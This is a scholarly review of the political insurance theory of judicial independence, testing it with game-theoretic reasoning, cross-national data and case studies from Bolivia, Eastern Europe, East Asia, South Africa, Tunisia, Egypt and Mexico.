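### Why the parties must be cautious and the judges moderate

The court in the repeated game adds 0.5 to the value of being out of office and takes only 0.2 from the value of governing. Many real checks may do little more than move influence from the winner to the loser. Suppose the court took 0.2 from the governing party and gave 0.2 to the other. At even odds of holding office, a party would average 0.5 with or without the court, so a risk-neutral government would have no reason to give up 0.2 today. A risk-averse government would still have a reason, because the court narrows the gap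 between winning and losing. On the square-root scale used earlier, it would respect the court at any discount factor above about 0.38.

Whether parties meet the requirement to look ahead also depends on what kind of parties they are. A party that has contested elections for fifty years can reasonably expect to be in opposition again, and to need the court then. A party built around one leader may not outlast him, and a leader about to retire may care little about his colleagues' prospects, though he may still care a great deal about his own safety.

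Judges also affect whether the bargain holds. If their rulings reduced the value of governing from 0.8 to 0.6, the lowest discount factor that sustains restraint at even odds would rise from 0.57 to 0.89. A court that favours one side threatens the bargain even more. If one party could expect only 0.6 in office and 0.2 out of it, it would average 0.4 with the court and 0.5 without, and would attack the court as soon as it could. Judges so cautious that they never rule against a government would also undermine the bargain, because they would give the losing party nothing worth preserving.

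Judges with secure jobs have no obvious reason to show such moderation. Rasmusen (1994), in *Judicial Legitimacy as a Repeated Game*, suggests that they want to influence the judges who come after them. A judge who decides cases on whim weakens the practice of following earlier decisions, which makes later judges less likely to follow his. But Rasmusen's game, like the one between the parties, has many equilibria, so moderation may not result. Ferejohn and Kramer (2002), in *Independent Judges, Dependent Judiciary*, describe a more direct pressure. The United States Constitution gives individual judges great independence but places them in an institution that is very open to political control. A judge who cannot lose her own job may still moderate a ruling to protect the court's budget or jurisdiction.

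### What it costs to attack a court

Even a government that expects to stay in power may leave a court alone if attacking it is expensive. Whittington, in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review*, starts from the observation that legislators can seldom punish judges for one ruling without damaging the court as a whole. They can add seats, cut the budget, let inflation erode salaries or take away whole classes of cases. All of these also affect future decisions, including some that the legislators would have liked. They must therefore judge the court on the whole range of its likely decisions. In Whittington's account, they should attack only if

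*D* > *U* + *C*,

where *D* is the harm they expect from decisions they dislike, *U* is the value of an independent court that shares their aims, and *C* is the political cost of the attack. If *D* were 20, *U* 15 and *C* 10, to take invented figures, they would tolerate the court. If public indifference reduced *C* to 3, they would attack it.

A constitution that is hard to amend does less to deter an attack on the courts than it may seem to. It makes particular rulings hard to reverse, and in the United States, amendments have overturned constitutional decisions only a handful of times. But Congress can use ordinary law to change the number of judges or which cases they hear. A difficult amendment procedure also doesn't restrain a government that can meet its requirements. Mexico's governing coalition met them in 2024, when it amended the constitution to have voters elect judges.

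Whittington finds several reasons why *U* may be positive. In the early nineteenth century, Congress sometimes granted the same piece of western land to more than one claimant. The Supreme Court held that a later grant could not take away property rights created by an earlier one. Whittington, drawing on work by Mark Graber, treats this as a case of judges correcting legislators' mistakes. A government can take more risks with new laws if a friendly court will strike down the ones that go wrong, though Whittington acknowledges that it could also learn of many such mistakes from its own committees and officials. He adds that courts can keep policy stable, discipline other officials and help a party manage electoral uncertainty. Of these four benefits, only the last is insurance against losing office, so a court that rarely obstructs the government might survive even under a party that expects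 to keep winning.

Boston, Carlson and colleagues argue in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* that competition in a legislature can also make courts more independent in practice, for reasons unrelated to the fear of defeat. In their model, closer competition for seats makes it harder for legislators to enact their programmes, whatever the chance that the government will change. A divided legislature may also be unable to agree on what to do about the judges. If close elections and strong courts occur together, mutual restraint is only one possible reason.

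The political cost *C* depends largely on how citizens react. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises an argument that the political scientist Barry Weingast developed, partly with Sonia Mittal. In this argument, a lasting constitution must lower the stakes of losing office and have rules clear enough for citizens to agree on when a government has broken them. A million people protesting together may bring down a government, but someone protesting alone risks arrest and achieves nothing, so each person needs some assurance that others will see the same breach and respond to it. Citizens can more easily agree on a breach of "no president may serve more than two terms" than of "presidents may serve for a reasonable period". The constitution must also adapt to technological and demographic change without losing these qualities.

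Courts may have public support of their own. In his doctoral dissertation, *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, Epperly (2012) summarises an argument by Georg Vanberg, a scholar of Germany's constitutional court, that democratic governments respect judicial independence because they fear a backlash from voters. Citing Tamir Moustafa's research on Egypt, Epperly adds that open interference with judges can provoke protest even in a one-party autocracy. But this support may be weakest when political insurance most depends on it. Even if a court is popular for defending ordinary citizens, few people will demonstrate to defend it when it blocks the prosecution of a president they have just voted out.

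### Judges who desert an outgoing government

These arguments explain why a successor might leave the judges alone, but they assume that the judges will then protect the party that has lost. Gretchen Helmke's research on Argentina under dictatorship and democracy, including her 2002 article *The Logic of Strategic Defection*, gives reason to doubt this. According to Epperly, Helmke's work showed that judges' decisions outside stable democracies depend on how strong the government is and how firmly it holds power. If a judge expects the present government to fall and the next one can dismiss her, she has reason to start ruling against the present one before it goes.

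The incumbent's coverage, *q* in the first section's notation, would then fall just as *p*, the chance of losing office, rose. Cooperation in the repeated game would also be harder to sustain. If judges' desertion reduced the value of being out of office under the court from 0.5 to 0.2, parties with even odds of holding office would gain nothing on average from keeping the court.

Judges are most likely to desert an incumbent that is losing power if it has kept them dependent. Judges who follow whoever is in power will probably follow the next government too. A judge with a long term that the successor cannot shorten has less to gain from switching sides. An observer who measured independence by counting rulings against the government could easily mistake desertion for independence, since both would mean more defeats for the incumbent in its last months.

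### Whether independent courts keep former leaders safe

Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, avoids that problem by looking at what happened to leaders after they left office. Using data for 1960 to 2004, he found that leaders were significantly more likely to escape punishment where courts were more independent. His dissertation describes an earlier version of the test, which covered 1960 to 2000 and had up to 1,077 observations. He used Archigos, a data set that identifies each country's effective ruler and records whether that person suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office. About a quarter of the leaders were punished. He measured judicial independence on a scale from 0 to 1 that Drew Linzer and Jeffrey Staton had built from eight existing indicators.

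In the three versions of the analysis for which he plots the results, leaders facing the least independent courts had a predicted 65 to 77 per cent chance of going unpunished, compared with at least 97 per cent for leaders facing the most independent courts. If courts caused the whole difference, they would remove roughly nine-tenths of a leader's risk of punishment, which would be very high coverage. But this compares the two ends of the scale, and few countries move that far under one leader.

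Democracy and wealth account for much of the raw association. When Epperly controlled for both, the coefficient for judicial independence fell by more than half, but the association remained. It also remained in versions that controlled for war, economic growth, inflation, the system of government or how long a country had been democratic. Whether the leader had come to power by regular means made no significant difference.

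The results for particular punishments fit the theory less neatly. The association was strongest for exile. It was weaker for imprisonment, and no longer statistically significant once the analysis included growth and inflation. For death it was not significant, though there were at most 50 such cases. Courts are most directly involved in imprisonment, so one might expect the clearest effect there. Leaders may flee because they expect an unfair trial, in which case independent courts would prevent exile by making it safer to stay, but the data do not record why each leader left the country.

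Epperly also could not tell whether courts protected leaders by throwing out prosecutions or by discouraging successors from bringing them. A harder problem is that if rivals leave courts independent because they have learned to restrain themselves, as Stephenson's theory holds, the same restraint might stop them from jailing one another. Independent judges and unpunished leaders would then occur together even if no judge had ever protected a former leader. The results are therefore good evidence that leaders are safer in countries with independent courts, but weaker evidence that creating such a court would make a leader safer.

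### How Bolivia's governing party undid its own bargain

Bolivia's constitution of 2009 had several of the features that should have made protection last. Evo Morales had become president in 2006, and his party, the Movement to Socialism (MAS), had a majority in the assembly that began writing the constitution that August, but not the two-thirds needed to approve the text. After the conflict grew violent, the MAS reached an agreement with the opposition in 2008, and Congress passed the final draft by the required majority.

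Verdugo shows what the opposition obtained by comparing successive drafts of the constitution. The MAS at first wanted no limit on presidential terms. The 2007 draft allowed one consecutive re-election but did not count Morales's current term, so he could have run twice more. The final version counted that term, so he could run only once more. It also made the constitution harder to amend. Under the 2007 draft, an absolute majority of legislators could have put an amendment to a referendum, but the final text raised that threshold to two-thirds. Changes to the constitution's fundamental principles required a new constituent assembly.

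The Constitutional Court was supposed to enforce these rules, but it was a weak protection for the opposition from the start. Between 2006 and 2008 the MAS had forced judges of the previous constitutional tribunal to resign and left their seats empty. Voters would elect the new court's seven judges from a list that two-thirds of the legislature had approved, so a coalition with that many seats could choose every candidate. Aguirre Heredia, writing in a Bolivian law review, concludes that electing judges weakened the separation of powers instead of strengthening the judiciary.

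In 2013 the legislature passed a law that again did not count Morales's first term toward the limit, on the ground that it had begun before the new constitution. This contradicted a clause of the constitution, but the court accepted the law, and Morales won a third term in 2014. His supporters then proposed an amendment to let him run again. The court let them use the ordinary procedure, which required a referendum but no constituent assembly, and they narrowly lost the referendum in 2016. Up to that point, the referendum requirement had worked as the opposition must have hoped.

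MAS legislators then asked the court to set aside the constitution's own limits on re-election. In November 2017 it did so unanimously, holding that the limits violated political rights under the American Convention on Human Rights. The judges claimed to follow the drafters' intentions, but relied on the early drafts written before the compromise with the opposition. They quoted a report in which the president of the legislature said the limit had been included to make approval of the constitution possible, but did not mention the referendum.

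Verdugo found no direct evidence that the negotiators discussed the court as insurance. He infers that purpose from their debates about re-election limits, which the court would have to enforce. The case is therefore stronger evidence about the bargain over term limits than about why Bolivia created a constitutional court. It fits Stephenson's condition of adequate competition well. The MAS accepted limits when it needed its opponents' votes, and removed them after it had become dominant and had little reason to expect a long period in opposition. Removing the limit on Morales also improved the party's chances of staying in power. When removing a limit has that effect, cooperation in the repeated game breaks down even between evenly matched rivals.

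The case also shows how a government can avoid the consequences that are supposed to deter a breach. The judges gave the MAS a legal reason to ignore the limit, so it did not need to win another referendum or defy them. Citizens who wanted to defend a clear rule now had to explain why the country's highest constitutional authority was wrong about it. Verdugo concludes that incumbents may delay putting such protections into effect or later remove them by legal means, and that a constitutional court may help. Courts in Venezuela, Ecuador, Nicaragua and Honduras had also challenged limits on presidential terms, although Colombia's court had struck down an amendment that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a second re-election. Even a clearly worded term limit therefore gives the opposition little protection if the governing party can choose the judges who interpret it.

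## Evidence from the writing of new constitutions

The writing of a new constitution offers the clearest test of the insurance theory, because the parties choose the rules before they know who will govern under them. Researchers can also compare the resulting texts. But a constitution records only what its drafters promised, so this evidence is mainly about de jure independence. Researchers must also find out what the drafters expected when they signed.

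### Eighteen courts in the former Soviet bloc

Almost every country that abandoned communism after 1989 created a constitutional court, usually on the German pattern of a special court with sole power to review laws. Ginsburg used differences among these courts to test whether courts were stronger where the leading party was weaker.

He measured party strength as the gap in seat share between the two largest parties or blocs in the legislature. The gap ranged from 3 percentage points in Belarus to 59 in Romania. He preferred this measure to counting parties because a legislature with two equally large parties would have a low count even though neither party could be sure of winning.

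He then measured the number of judges on each court, the length of their terms, and access to the court. He used the number of judges on the assumption that a larger bench makes fewer mistakes. Lifetime appointments were entered as eleven years, the longest fixed term in the data. Access scored 1 if citizens could petition the court or ordinary judges could refer cases to it, and 0 if only political bodies could. He also put the three measures on a common scale and added them to make an index, then ran a separate regression for each measure and for the index, with party strength as the only explanatory variable.

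| Feature of the court | Predicted change if the seat gap rose from 0 to 100 points | t-statistic | Confidence level reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | −10.2 | −2.30 | 95% |
| Term in years | −3.05 | −1.22 | 75% |
| Access (0 or 1) | −0.71 | −1.03 | 70% |
| Combined index | −6.49 | −2.47 | 97% |

All four coefficients are negative, as the insurance theory predicts, while the precommitment theory predicts positive ones. Only the results for court size and the index are statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. The seat gap averaged 21 points where access to the court was open and 30 where it was closed, but the closed group includes Belarus and the Czech Republic, where the gap was tiny.

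The article prints the coefficient for court size as −.10, which would mean that even total dominance reduced the court by only a tenth of a judge. Repeating the regression with the article's country data gives −10.2 and reproduces the constant and t-statistic that Ginsburg reports, so the printed figure is almost certainly a misprint. With the corrected figure, a ten-point larger lead is associated with about one fewer judge. Party strength accounts for about a quarter of the variation in court size.

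With only eighteen countries, a single one can change the result. Leaving out the Czech Republic moves the finding on court size just below the 95 per cent threshold. Armenia combined a 58-point gap with lifetime appointments, and leaving it out doubles the coefficient for term length and makes it significant. The regressions also do not control for population, although a large country may need more judges because it produces more cases. Ukraine had nineteen judges and Russia fifteen, while Moldova had six. Estonia does not fit that pattern, since it is small but had seventeen.

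A deeper problem is that Ginsburg mostly measured party strength after the constitutions were written. Communist legislatures before the transition had usually contained one party, so he relied on the first election under the new constitution, which he admits is an imperfect guide to the earlier balance. A party that wrote the rules fully confident of winning and then lost badly would look weak in these data, although under the theory its confidence should have shaped the court. The constitution could also affect the gap in seats between parties, for example by introducing proportional representation. And that gap reveals little about a powerful presidency. Belarus had the smallest gap of all, yet Alexander Lukashenko has been president since 1994.

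### Bulgaria, Romania and Hungary

When discussing particular countries, Ginsburg instead compares communist parties that kept control of the drafting with those that lost it. In Bulgaria and Romania, the old party survived intact and could pass a new constitution quickly. Bulgaria gave ordinary citizens no access to its constitutional court, and Romania followed the restrictive French design. In Hungary, where the communists were thoroughly discredited and the new parties were scattered, even foreigners could petition the court to review a law.

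The contrast fits the theory, but the seat-gap measure doesn't capture it. Romania's leading party was 59 points ahead, as expected. The leading parties in Bulgaria and Hungary had nearly equal leads, of 17 and 18 points, but the two countries had opposite rules on access to the court. Either control of the drafting mattered more than the later election result, or something else made the difference. The countries' histories support the first explanation, though a researcher who already knows which court was open can easily find a political reason for it.

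Issacharoff (2009), in *Constitutional Courts and the Boundaries of Democracy*, cites an estimate that Hungary's constitutional court struck down a third of all legislation passed between 1989 and 1995, and believes that it gained wide public acceptance nonetheless. In 2012, Hungary ended open petitions, which had let people ask the court to review laws that did not affect them. It did so under a new constitution that Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had passed alone with its two-thirds majority. People whose own rights were at stake could still complain to the court, and could now challenge the rulings of ordinary courts as well. Ginsburg's argument would predict that a dominant party would abolish open petitions, and Fidesz had its majority before the change. The wider right of complaint fits his argument less well.

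### Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia

Ginsburg's book examines three Asian courts in more detail. Taiwan's is the most useful for the theory because the balance of power changed during drafting. Its constitution dates from the 1940s, when the Republic of China still governed the mainland. According to Ginsburg's talk in Ginsburg and colleagues, the ruling Kuomintang (KMT) first negotiated with the Communists and other parties, and the proposal at that stage was for a fairly powerful American-style court that citizens could use. The Communists then withdrew, leaving the KMT under Chiang Kai-shek in sole control, and the final text provided for more limited review.

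The court became weaker as the drafting became less competitive, while the country and much of the membership stayed the same. This removes many, but not all, of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. The two sides were moving towards full civil war, which would have given the KMT a reason to want fewer limits on its power even if it had expected elections.

Taiwan's constitutional judges, known as the Grand Justices, worked normally until they ruled against the legislature, which punished them for it. In 1960 they ordered the government to hand over the administration of the lower courts, and the government ignored the ruling for twenty years. They became more active as Taiwan moved to democracy in the late 1980s. Ginsburg suggests that the KMT might have tolerated this because it still expected to win but could no longer be certain. The court could also have grown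 bolder simply because a weaker government was less able to punish it.

South Korea's three-party negotiation of 1987 is closer to the theory's ideal case of even odds, and it produced a court that accepts petitions from citizens. In 2004 the National Assembly voted by 193 to 2 to impeach President Roh Moo-hyun, with his supporters abstaining or shut out of the vote. According to Issacharoff, the court found that Roh had broken the law in three ways, including by publicly favouring a party before an election, but reinstated him because it judged the breaches too minor to justify removing an elected president. A politician facing a hostile legislature would want this kind of protection, but the court did not give it to Park Geun-hye, whom it removed in 2017, or to Yoon Suk Yeol, whom it removed in 2025.

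Mongolia fits the insurance theory less well. Several parties helped draft its 1992 constitution, but the former communists, the Mongolian People's Revolutionary Party, did not lose power until 1996. Under the theory, a party in that position should have wanted a weak court. The court's nine judges did receive terms of only six years, among the shortest in Ginsburg's sample, but people outside the political elite could bring cases to it.

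In 1996, as soon as the old rulers lost, the court held that members of parliament could not serve in the new coalition's cabinet. The judges first had to decide whether Mongolia had a presidential or a parliamentary system, which the constitution had apparently left open. The ruling restricted the new government just when the former communists had gone into opposition, so they got something like insurance, whether or not they had planned it. Issacharoff offers a different reason for creating such courts. Drafters short of time and trust cannot settle every question, so they need judges to fill the gaps, even when everyone knows who will win.

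Ginsburg accepts that a party which later becomes dominant can undermine any of these courts, but he argues that doing so harms the party. His example is Boris Yeltsin, who damaged his reputation abroad when he got rid of Russia's first constitutional court in 1993. The example also shows that a president may be willing to accept such harm.

### South Africa's two-stage settlement

The National Party, which had governed South Africa under apartheid since 1948, did not face this kind of uncertainty. Once black South Africans could vote, it was bound to lose to the African National Congress (ANC). But until the election, it controlled the state, including the army and police, and could delay the transfer of power. The ANC therefore had a reason to offer the party the protection of a court in return for an early vote, although by the earlier reasoning about likely losers it should have refused.

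The National Party would lose most of its bargaining power on election day. Its opponents also insisted that an elected body should write the constitution, and the ANC would dominate any such body. Venter's *South Africa Introductory Notes* dates the constitution-writing from December 1991, when multi-party talks opened, to February 1997, when the final text came into force. The parties settled on two stages. They negotiated an interim constitution in 1993 and held the first democratic election under it in April 1994. The two houses of the new parliament then sat together as a Constitutional Assembly and wrote the final version.

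In *South Africa's Constitutional Court*, Klug describes how the negotiators linked the interim and final constitutions. They attached a list of Constitutional Principles to the interim text to assure those about to lose power that the final text would respect their basic concerns. They also created a Constitutional Court with the unusual task of certifying that the final constitution complied with the principles, and the text could not take effect without its approval. The court thus insured the outgoing rulers against both the next constitution and the next government's laws.

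South Africa's history gave little reason to expect this. South Africa had long rejected judicial review of legislation, and just before the transition all the major parties still assumed that a democratic parliament would be sovereign. The ANC had fought for majority rule, and the existing judges had applied apartheid law. A sudden general enthusiasm for rights might explain a bill of rights but, as Klug points out, not why people would entrust those rights to judges.

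The parties argued most about who the judges would be. The outgoing National Party government, supported by the chief justice, wanted a special chamber inside the existing appeal court, where its own appointees sat, but the negotiators created a separate court. Under an early proposal, an all-party committee would have nominated each judge, and 75 per cent of both houses would have had to approve the choice. The final dispute over appointments nearly broke up the talks. Under the compromise, the new president chose the court's head after consulting the cabinet and the chief justice, picked four members from among existing judges, and took six from a list drawn up by a commission on which lawyers outnumbered others by two to one. The judges would serve one seven-year term. Nelson Mandela, who succeeded the National Party in government, therefore appointed the judges who would enforce that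 party's protection, although he could not choose most of them freely.

### What the National Party won and lost

The ANC held about 64 per cent of the seats in the Constitutional Assembly, just short of the two-thirds it needed to adopt the final text. That gave other parties some leverage, but if the assembly failed to reach two-thirds, the ANC could eventually call a referendum and win with 60 per cent of the vote. It had received almost 63 per cent in 1994, so the threat was believable.

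The threat was nearly used. Davis (1996), in *High drama in constitutional danger zone*, reported that after an all-night session the ANC's negotiators declared deadlock on property rights, single-language schools, and employers' right to lock out workers. The settlement that followed gave the National Party only part of what it had wanted since 1993.

| Protection sought | Result |
|---|---|
| A two-thirds majority to amend the constitution | Won |
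| Proportional representation | Won |
| Constitutional review by the existing appeal court | Lost to a separate court |
| A lasting share in government | Guaranteed cabinet places until 1999, none afterwards |
| A strong right to property | Won in part, with room for land reform |
| Schools teaching only in Afrikaans | The state must consider them but need not provide them |
| Employers' right to lock out workers | Lost |

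HuffPost's *The Malherbe Paper* describes an internal paper that argued for accepting the draft and counted the amendment rule, proportional representation, regular elections, an independent judiciary and a bill of rights among the party's gains. The paper probably exaggerates the party's influence, because it was written to persuade the party's leaders to vote yes, and the ANC also wanted elections and a bill of rights. The party's other gains protected policy and power. With a fifth of the vote and a few allies, it could block amendments.

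The Mail & Guardian reported that the National Party and the Freedom Front, a smaller Afrikaner party, both wanted mechanisms to protect Afrikaans and hoped to present them as victories before local elections. Parties may therefore seek a clause because it helps them in the next election, even if it offers little protection in the long run.

The interim constitution also protected individuals by promising amnesty for politically motivated crimes and guaranteeing pensions for those who had served in the apartheid parliament, with a matching provision for the ANC's side. *NP's last grab at the till* (Edmunds, 1996) reports that on the last night of the 1996 talks, the National Party made a further proposal for special pensions for long-serving members.

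In September 1996 the Constitutional Court refused to certify the text. Among other faults, it found that the provinces would have substantially less power than the principles required and that the bill of rights was too easy to amend. The assembly made changes, and the court approved the new version in December. The judges, whom Mandela had appointed, had sent back his party's constitution, but they enforced only what the parties had written into the principles. They rejected the complaint that employers should have a right to lock out workers, because no principle promised one.

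Klug reports that over its first decade the court decided about 25 cases a year and ruled against the government in roughly 40 per cent of them. This is weaker evidence that the court protected the old rulers than it seems, because most of the laws it struck down in the early years were apartheid laws passed by the National Party, which had helped to create the court. The new government had no reason to resist those rulings. One of the first major ones abolished the death penalty when as many as 400 people were awaiting execution. By the time the judges had to confront the new government's own policies, they had a reputation at home and abroad that made them harder to attack.

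### Property rights and "insurance swaps"

The outgoing side cared most about protecting property, and the ANC had good reason to fear a strong property right because judges could use it to block land reform or rent control. In a 2011 article in the *Constitutional Court Review*, Rosalind Dixon and Ginsburg described how the parties might have overcome this. A left-wing party can try to keep property rights out of the constitution, as Canada's New Democratic Party did in 1982, but conservatives will often abandon negotiations without them. It can instead accept a property right and demand rights to housing, land and collective bargaining in exchange. Dixon and Ginsburg call this an "insurance swap", after the financial contracts in which two parties exchange risks.

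Suppose parliament passes a law making it harder to evict squatters, and landowners challenge it under the right to property. If the constitution contains only that right, the judges might strike the law down. If it also contains a right of access to housing, the government can defend the law on constitutional grounds, and the judges have to weigh the two rights. The conservatives still have their property right, but it is less likely to defeat social legislation.

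Dixon and Ginsburg argue that in 1995 the opposition was more willing to give way on social rights than on the core of the property right, which it treated as a condition of any deal. They add that the court's later rulings fit a balance between the two. In one case, a public school stood on land owned by a trust. The judges held that the trust could enforce its property right but must not impair the children's access to education. Dixon and Ginsburg acknowledge that the rulings may match their theory by coincidence.

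According to Ginsburg, a similar bargain lay behind West Germany's 1949 constitution. Some drafters stressed economic and social rights, while others stressed rights such as property, and an accessible court suited both groups.

However, the swap fits the idea of political insurance only loosely. The ANC was protecting itself against how judges might use a right that the National Party had demanded. It did not need protection from a successor, because it expected to govern for a long time. In the notation of the first section, its *p* was close to zero, yet it still wanted certain constitutional rights because they would make governing easier.

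Participants and scholars of the ANC also dispute that it was trading at all. Theunis Roux accepts that the clause can be seen as a swap but thinks it is better seen as reflecting the ANC's own tradition, which had long combined respect for property with demands for redistribution. Daily Maverick reported that the ANC negotiator Valli Moosa denied that his party had made any concessions, even on property. Politicians seldom like to admit concessions, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the National Party, which stated in a submission on the final text that it had accepted the interim clause's wording on compensation in the interests of a settlement. Albie Sachs, another ANC negotiator, recalls that his side defeated attempts to entrench free enterprise and the rule that land could change hands only between a willing seller and a willing buyer.

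There is therefore good evidence that the parties bargained over property, but thinner evidence that each social right was granted in exchange for a property right. Ran Hirschl goes further and interprets the whole settlement as an old elite's move to shift power to judges. Whether or not he is right, the National Party's fear of what would follow the transfer of power explains its demands well. It does not explain why the ANC agreed, which depended on what the National Party could still withhold.

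### How long the drafting takes

Election results may be a poor record of what drafters expected. Aydin-Cakir (2023), in *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty*, proposes another measure, the time that drafting takes. Talks take longer when power is evenly spread, because everyone can hold out for better terms, than when one side dominates and the others give way quickly. The measure also takes account of citizens and civic groups, which seat shares leave out.

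She begins with Egypt and Tunisia, which both wrote constitutions after the uprisings of 2011. In Egypt's parliament, the leading Islamist party held 42 per cent of seats and the runner-up held 21 per cent. In Tunisia's assembly, the leading Islamist party held 41 per cent and the runner-up 13 per cent, so the gap was slightly larger. By Ginsburg's measure, Egypt should therefore have had somewhat stronger courts, but Tunisia's constitution gave judges much firmer protection.

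Egypt's assembly finished the constitution in eight months. Its chairman sometimes banned live broadcasts, and 29 of its 100 members resigned before the others approved the text. Tunisia's assembly took two years. It consulted more than 300 representatives of civic groups, held 44 public meetings and published several drafts. When the assassination of two secular politicians halted the process in 2013, the trade unions, the employers' union, the bar association and a human rights group mediated between the parties.

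Aydin-Cakir then examined the most recent constitutions of 140 countries, adopted between 1945 and 2018. She counted how many of six protections each text gave judges, such as life tenure, limits on dismissal and a secure salary or budget. Constitutions that took longer to draft tended to include more protections, after she controlled for who led the drafting, the level of democracy, ethnic divisions and the age of the regime. For a hypothetical country in which the executive led the drafting and voters approved the result, the estimated chance of a high level of protection rose from 24 per cent after one month of drafting to almost 60 per cent after five years.

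The difference is smaller over the usual range of drafting times. Drafting took fifteen months on average, and the estimated chance rises by about five percentage points for every ten months added. The longest processes are also unusual. Somalia's took six years, which may reflect how hard the country was to govern rather than how evenly its parties were matched.

Aydin-Cakir's explanation also differs somewhat from the insurance theory. Ginsburg holds that parties want strong courts because they are uncertain who will govern, whereas Aydin-Cakir argues that long talks reduce rivals' uncertainty about whether the next government will respect the court, by building trust between them and showing them that citizens will punish a breach. Her statistics cannot separate the two explanations, since an even balance of power would lengthen the talks under both.

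The Tunisian case contains some evidence for the older account. In July 2013, while Tunisia's assembly was still drafting the constitution, Egypt's army overthrew Egypt's Islamist government. Aydin-Cakir notes that this may have made Ennahda, the Islamist party leading the assembly, fear a similar fate. Ennahda made further compromises, accepted the final text in January 2014 and lost the election that October. If so, a party that had suddenly become more afraid of losing power agreed to stronger limits, although the mediators were also pressing it to agree.

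Egypt's Islamists had reason to distrust independent judges. In April 2012 an administrative court dissolved the first drafting assembly, which they dominated. A party that expects judges to be hostile will see little protection in strengthening them, even if it is likely to lose office.

Neither constitution did much to protect anyone. Egypt's lasted until the coup. Tunisia's parties never agreed on enough judges to open the constitutional court they had promised, so there was no such court when President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021. Aydin-Cakir limits her claim to what constitutions say, not how well they protect people.

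### Copied designs and European demands

Drafters usually borrow features of a new court from existing ones. South Korea, Mongolia and Bulgaria all adopted Italy's method of letting different branches of government choose judges separately, although the balance between their parties was quite different. Taiwan took from Germany the idea that its court should be able to dissolve political parties. This borrowing explains why courts in unlike countries resemble one another, which a theory based on local rivalries does not.

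New democracies also had a common reason to prefer a special court. The old regime had trained and promoted the ordinary judges, and Ginsburg observes that the public distrusted them. A party could share that distrust whether it was certain of winning or of losing. Fear of defeat may still have influenced which foreign model the drafters chose. Romania, which had a stronger leading party than Hungary, adopted a French-style design that allowed fewer challenges than Hungary's court did.

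Countries that hoped to join the European Union had another reason to create constitutional courts. Membership requires stable institutions that guarantee democracy and the rule of law, and Issacharoff describes the new courts as central to the effort to meet this requirement. He also notes that no new democracy of the period chose parliamentary sovereignty. If almost every country created judicial review regardless of its parties' electoral prospects, those prospects can explain only how strong the courts were.

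European demands are an incomplete explanation because the Union set out its formal conditions for membership in June 1993, when at least nine of the eighteen countries in Ginsburg's sample already had their constitutions. Governments may have guessed earlier what Europe would want, but Mongolia had no prospect of joining and still created a court.

Europe's demands do not explain who could use the courts either. Nine of the eighteen countries later joined the European Union. By Ginsburg's coding, five of those nine had opened their courts to citizens or to referrals from ordinary judges, compared with seven of the nine that did not join. The sample is too small to show that the prospect of membership made courts less open, but there is no evidence here that it made them more open.

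## Court reforms by sitting governments in Mexico, Argentina and Peru

Mexico, Argentina and Peru all wrote stronger courts into their constitutions in 1993 and 1994, under governments that expected to stay in office for several more years. This is surprising because a stronger court binds a sitting government at once, so a government should accept one only if it seriously fears defeat.

Jodi Finkel's *Judicial Reform as Political Insurance* compares the three countries by dividing reform into two stages. Initiation is the change to the constitution, and implementation is the ordinary legislation that puts the change into effect. For instance, if the constitution creates a new council for selecting judges, the council can't operate until the legislature passes a law deciding who will sit on it.

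### Why governments promise a reform and then delay it

Finkel (2004), in *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s*, explains the gap between the stages by when a government gains and loses from reform. It can gain as soon as it promises reform, because international lenders approve and an opposition party may trade its votes for reform when a president needs two-thirds of an assembly to change something else. The government loses only when judges start ruling against it, after it has received these benefits. In the 1990s, lenders neither paid more for implementation nor seriously punished delay, and an opposition party could not take back votes it had already cast.

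Fear of losing office therefore matters mainly at the second stage, implementation. A ruler without that fear may still promise independent courts in exchange for something else, if the trade is good enough, but will have no reason to create them. Finkel predicts that a governing party will implement reforms shortly before an election it expects to lose, and she treats a bad midterm result as the sign that it expects to lose. A researcher who counted only constitutional promises would mistake many promises made as part of a trade for insurance.

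### What Mexico changed in 1994

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed Mexico since 1929. Its presidential candidate officially received 93.6 per cent of the vote in 1976, but its 1994 candidate, Ernesto Zedillo, won with 48.7 per cent. The conservative National Action Party (PAN) took 25.9 per cent and the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) 16.6 per cent. The PRI also faced opposition governors and mayors, and international observers had made electoral fraud harder.

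Zedillo sent Congress a package of judicial reforms as soon as he took office that December. It replaced all 26 Supreme Court justices with a bench of eleven. The old justices had life tenure but stayed only about ten years on average, because many saw the court as a step towards a better political post. Their successors would serve staggered 15-year terms. Previously the president nominated one candidate for each vacancy, and the Senate confirmed the nominee by a simple majority. Now he would send three names, and the Senate would choose one by a two-thirds majority.

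Before the reform, the court had mainly heard *amparo* cases, in which a successful suit protected only the person who brought it. If the justices found a tax unconstitutional, the taxpayer who had sued could stop paying it, but everyone else still owed it. The reform also added two procedures through which the court could cancel a law or government act for the whole country. "Constitutional controversies" let public bodies, such as a state and the federal government, sue each other over which of them held a power. "Actions of unconstitutionality" let a third of the members of a legislature challenge a law it had passed.

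The PRI limited both powers in ways that reduced the risk to itself. Eight of the eleven justices had to agree before the court could cancel anything. Legislators had only 30 days after a law's publication to challenge it, which protected nearly everything the PRI had enacted over its decades in power. In constitutional controversies, a ruling applied beyond the parties only if a higher authority had sued a lower one, so a city that won against the federal government would protect only itself. The court could not review electoral laws at all.

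Finkel argues in *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* that this design protected the PRI where it was most vulnerable. The party could challenge opposition-governed states and cities while it held the presidency, and could challenge the new president if it lost. Only the second use is insurance in the strict sense. The first was useful to the PRI while it was still in office, which offset part of *c*, the cost of constraint, and made the reform attractive even at a lower risk of national defeat.

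The reform also needed PAN votes, because the PRI had two-thirds of the Senate but not of the Chamber of Deputies. Zedillo had proposed requiring 45 per cent of a legislature's members to support a challenge to a law. The PAN, which held a third of the seats in many northern state legislatures, got this reduced to 33 per cent. It also got the president's appointees to the new seven-member council for the lower courts cut from two to one. At least four of the new justices sympathised with the PAN, and a PAN member became attorney general. The PRD voted against the package, which it thought too weak and likely to reduce pressure for more thorough reform.

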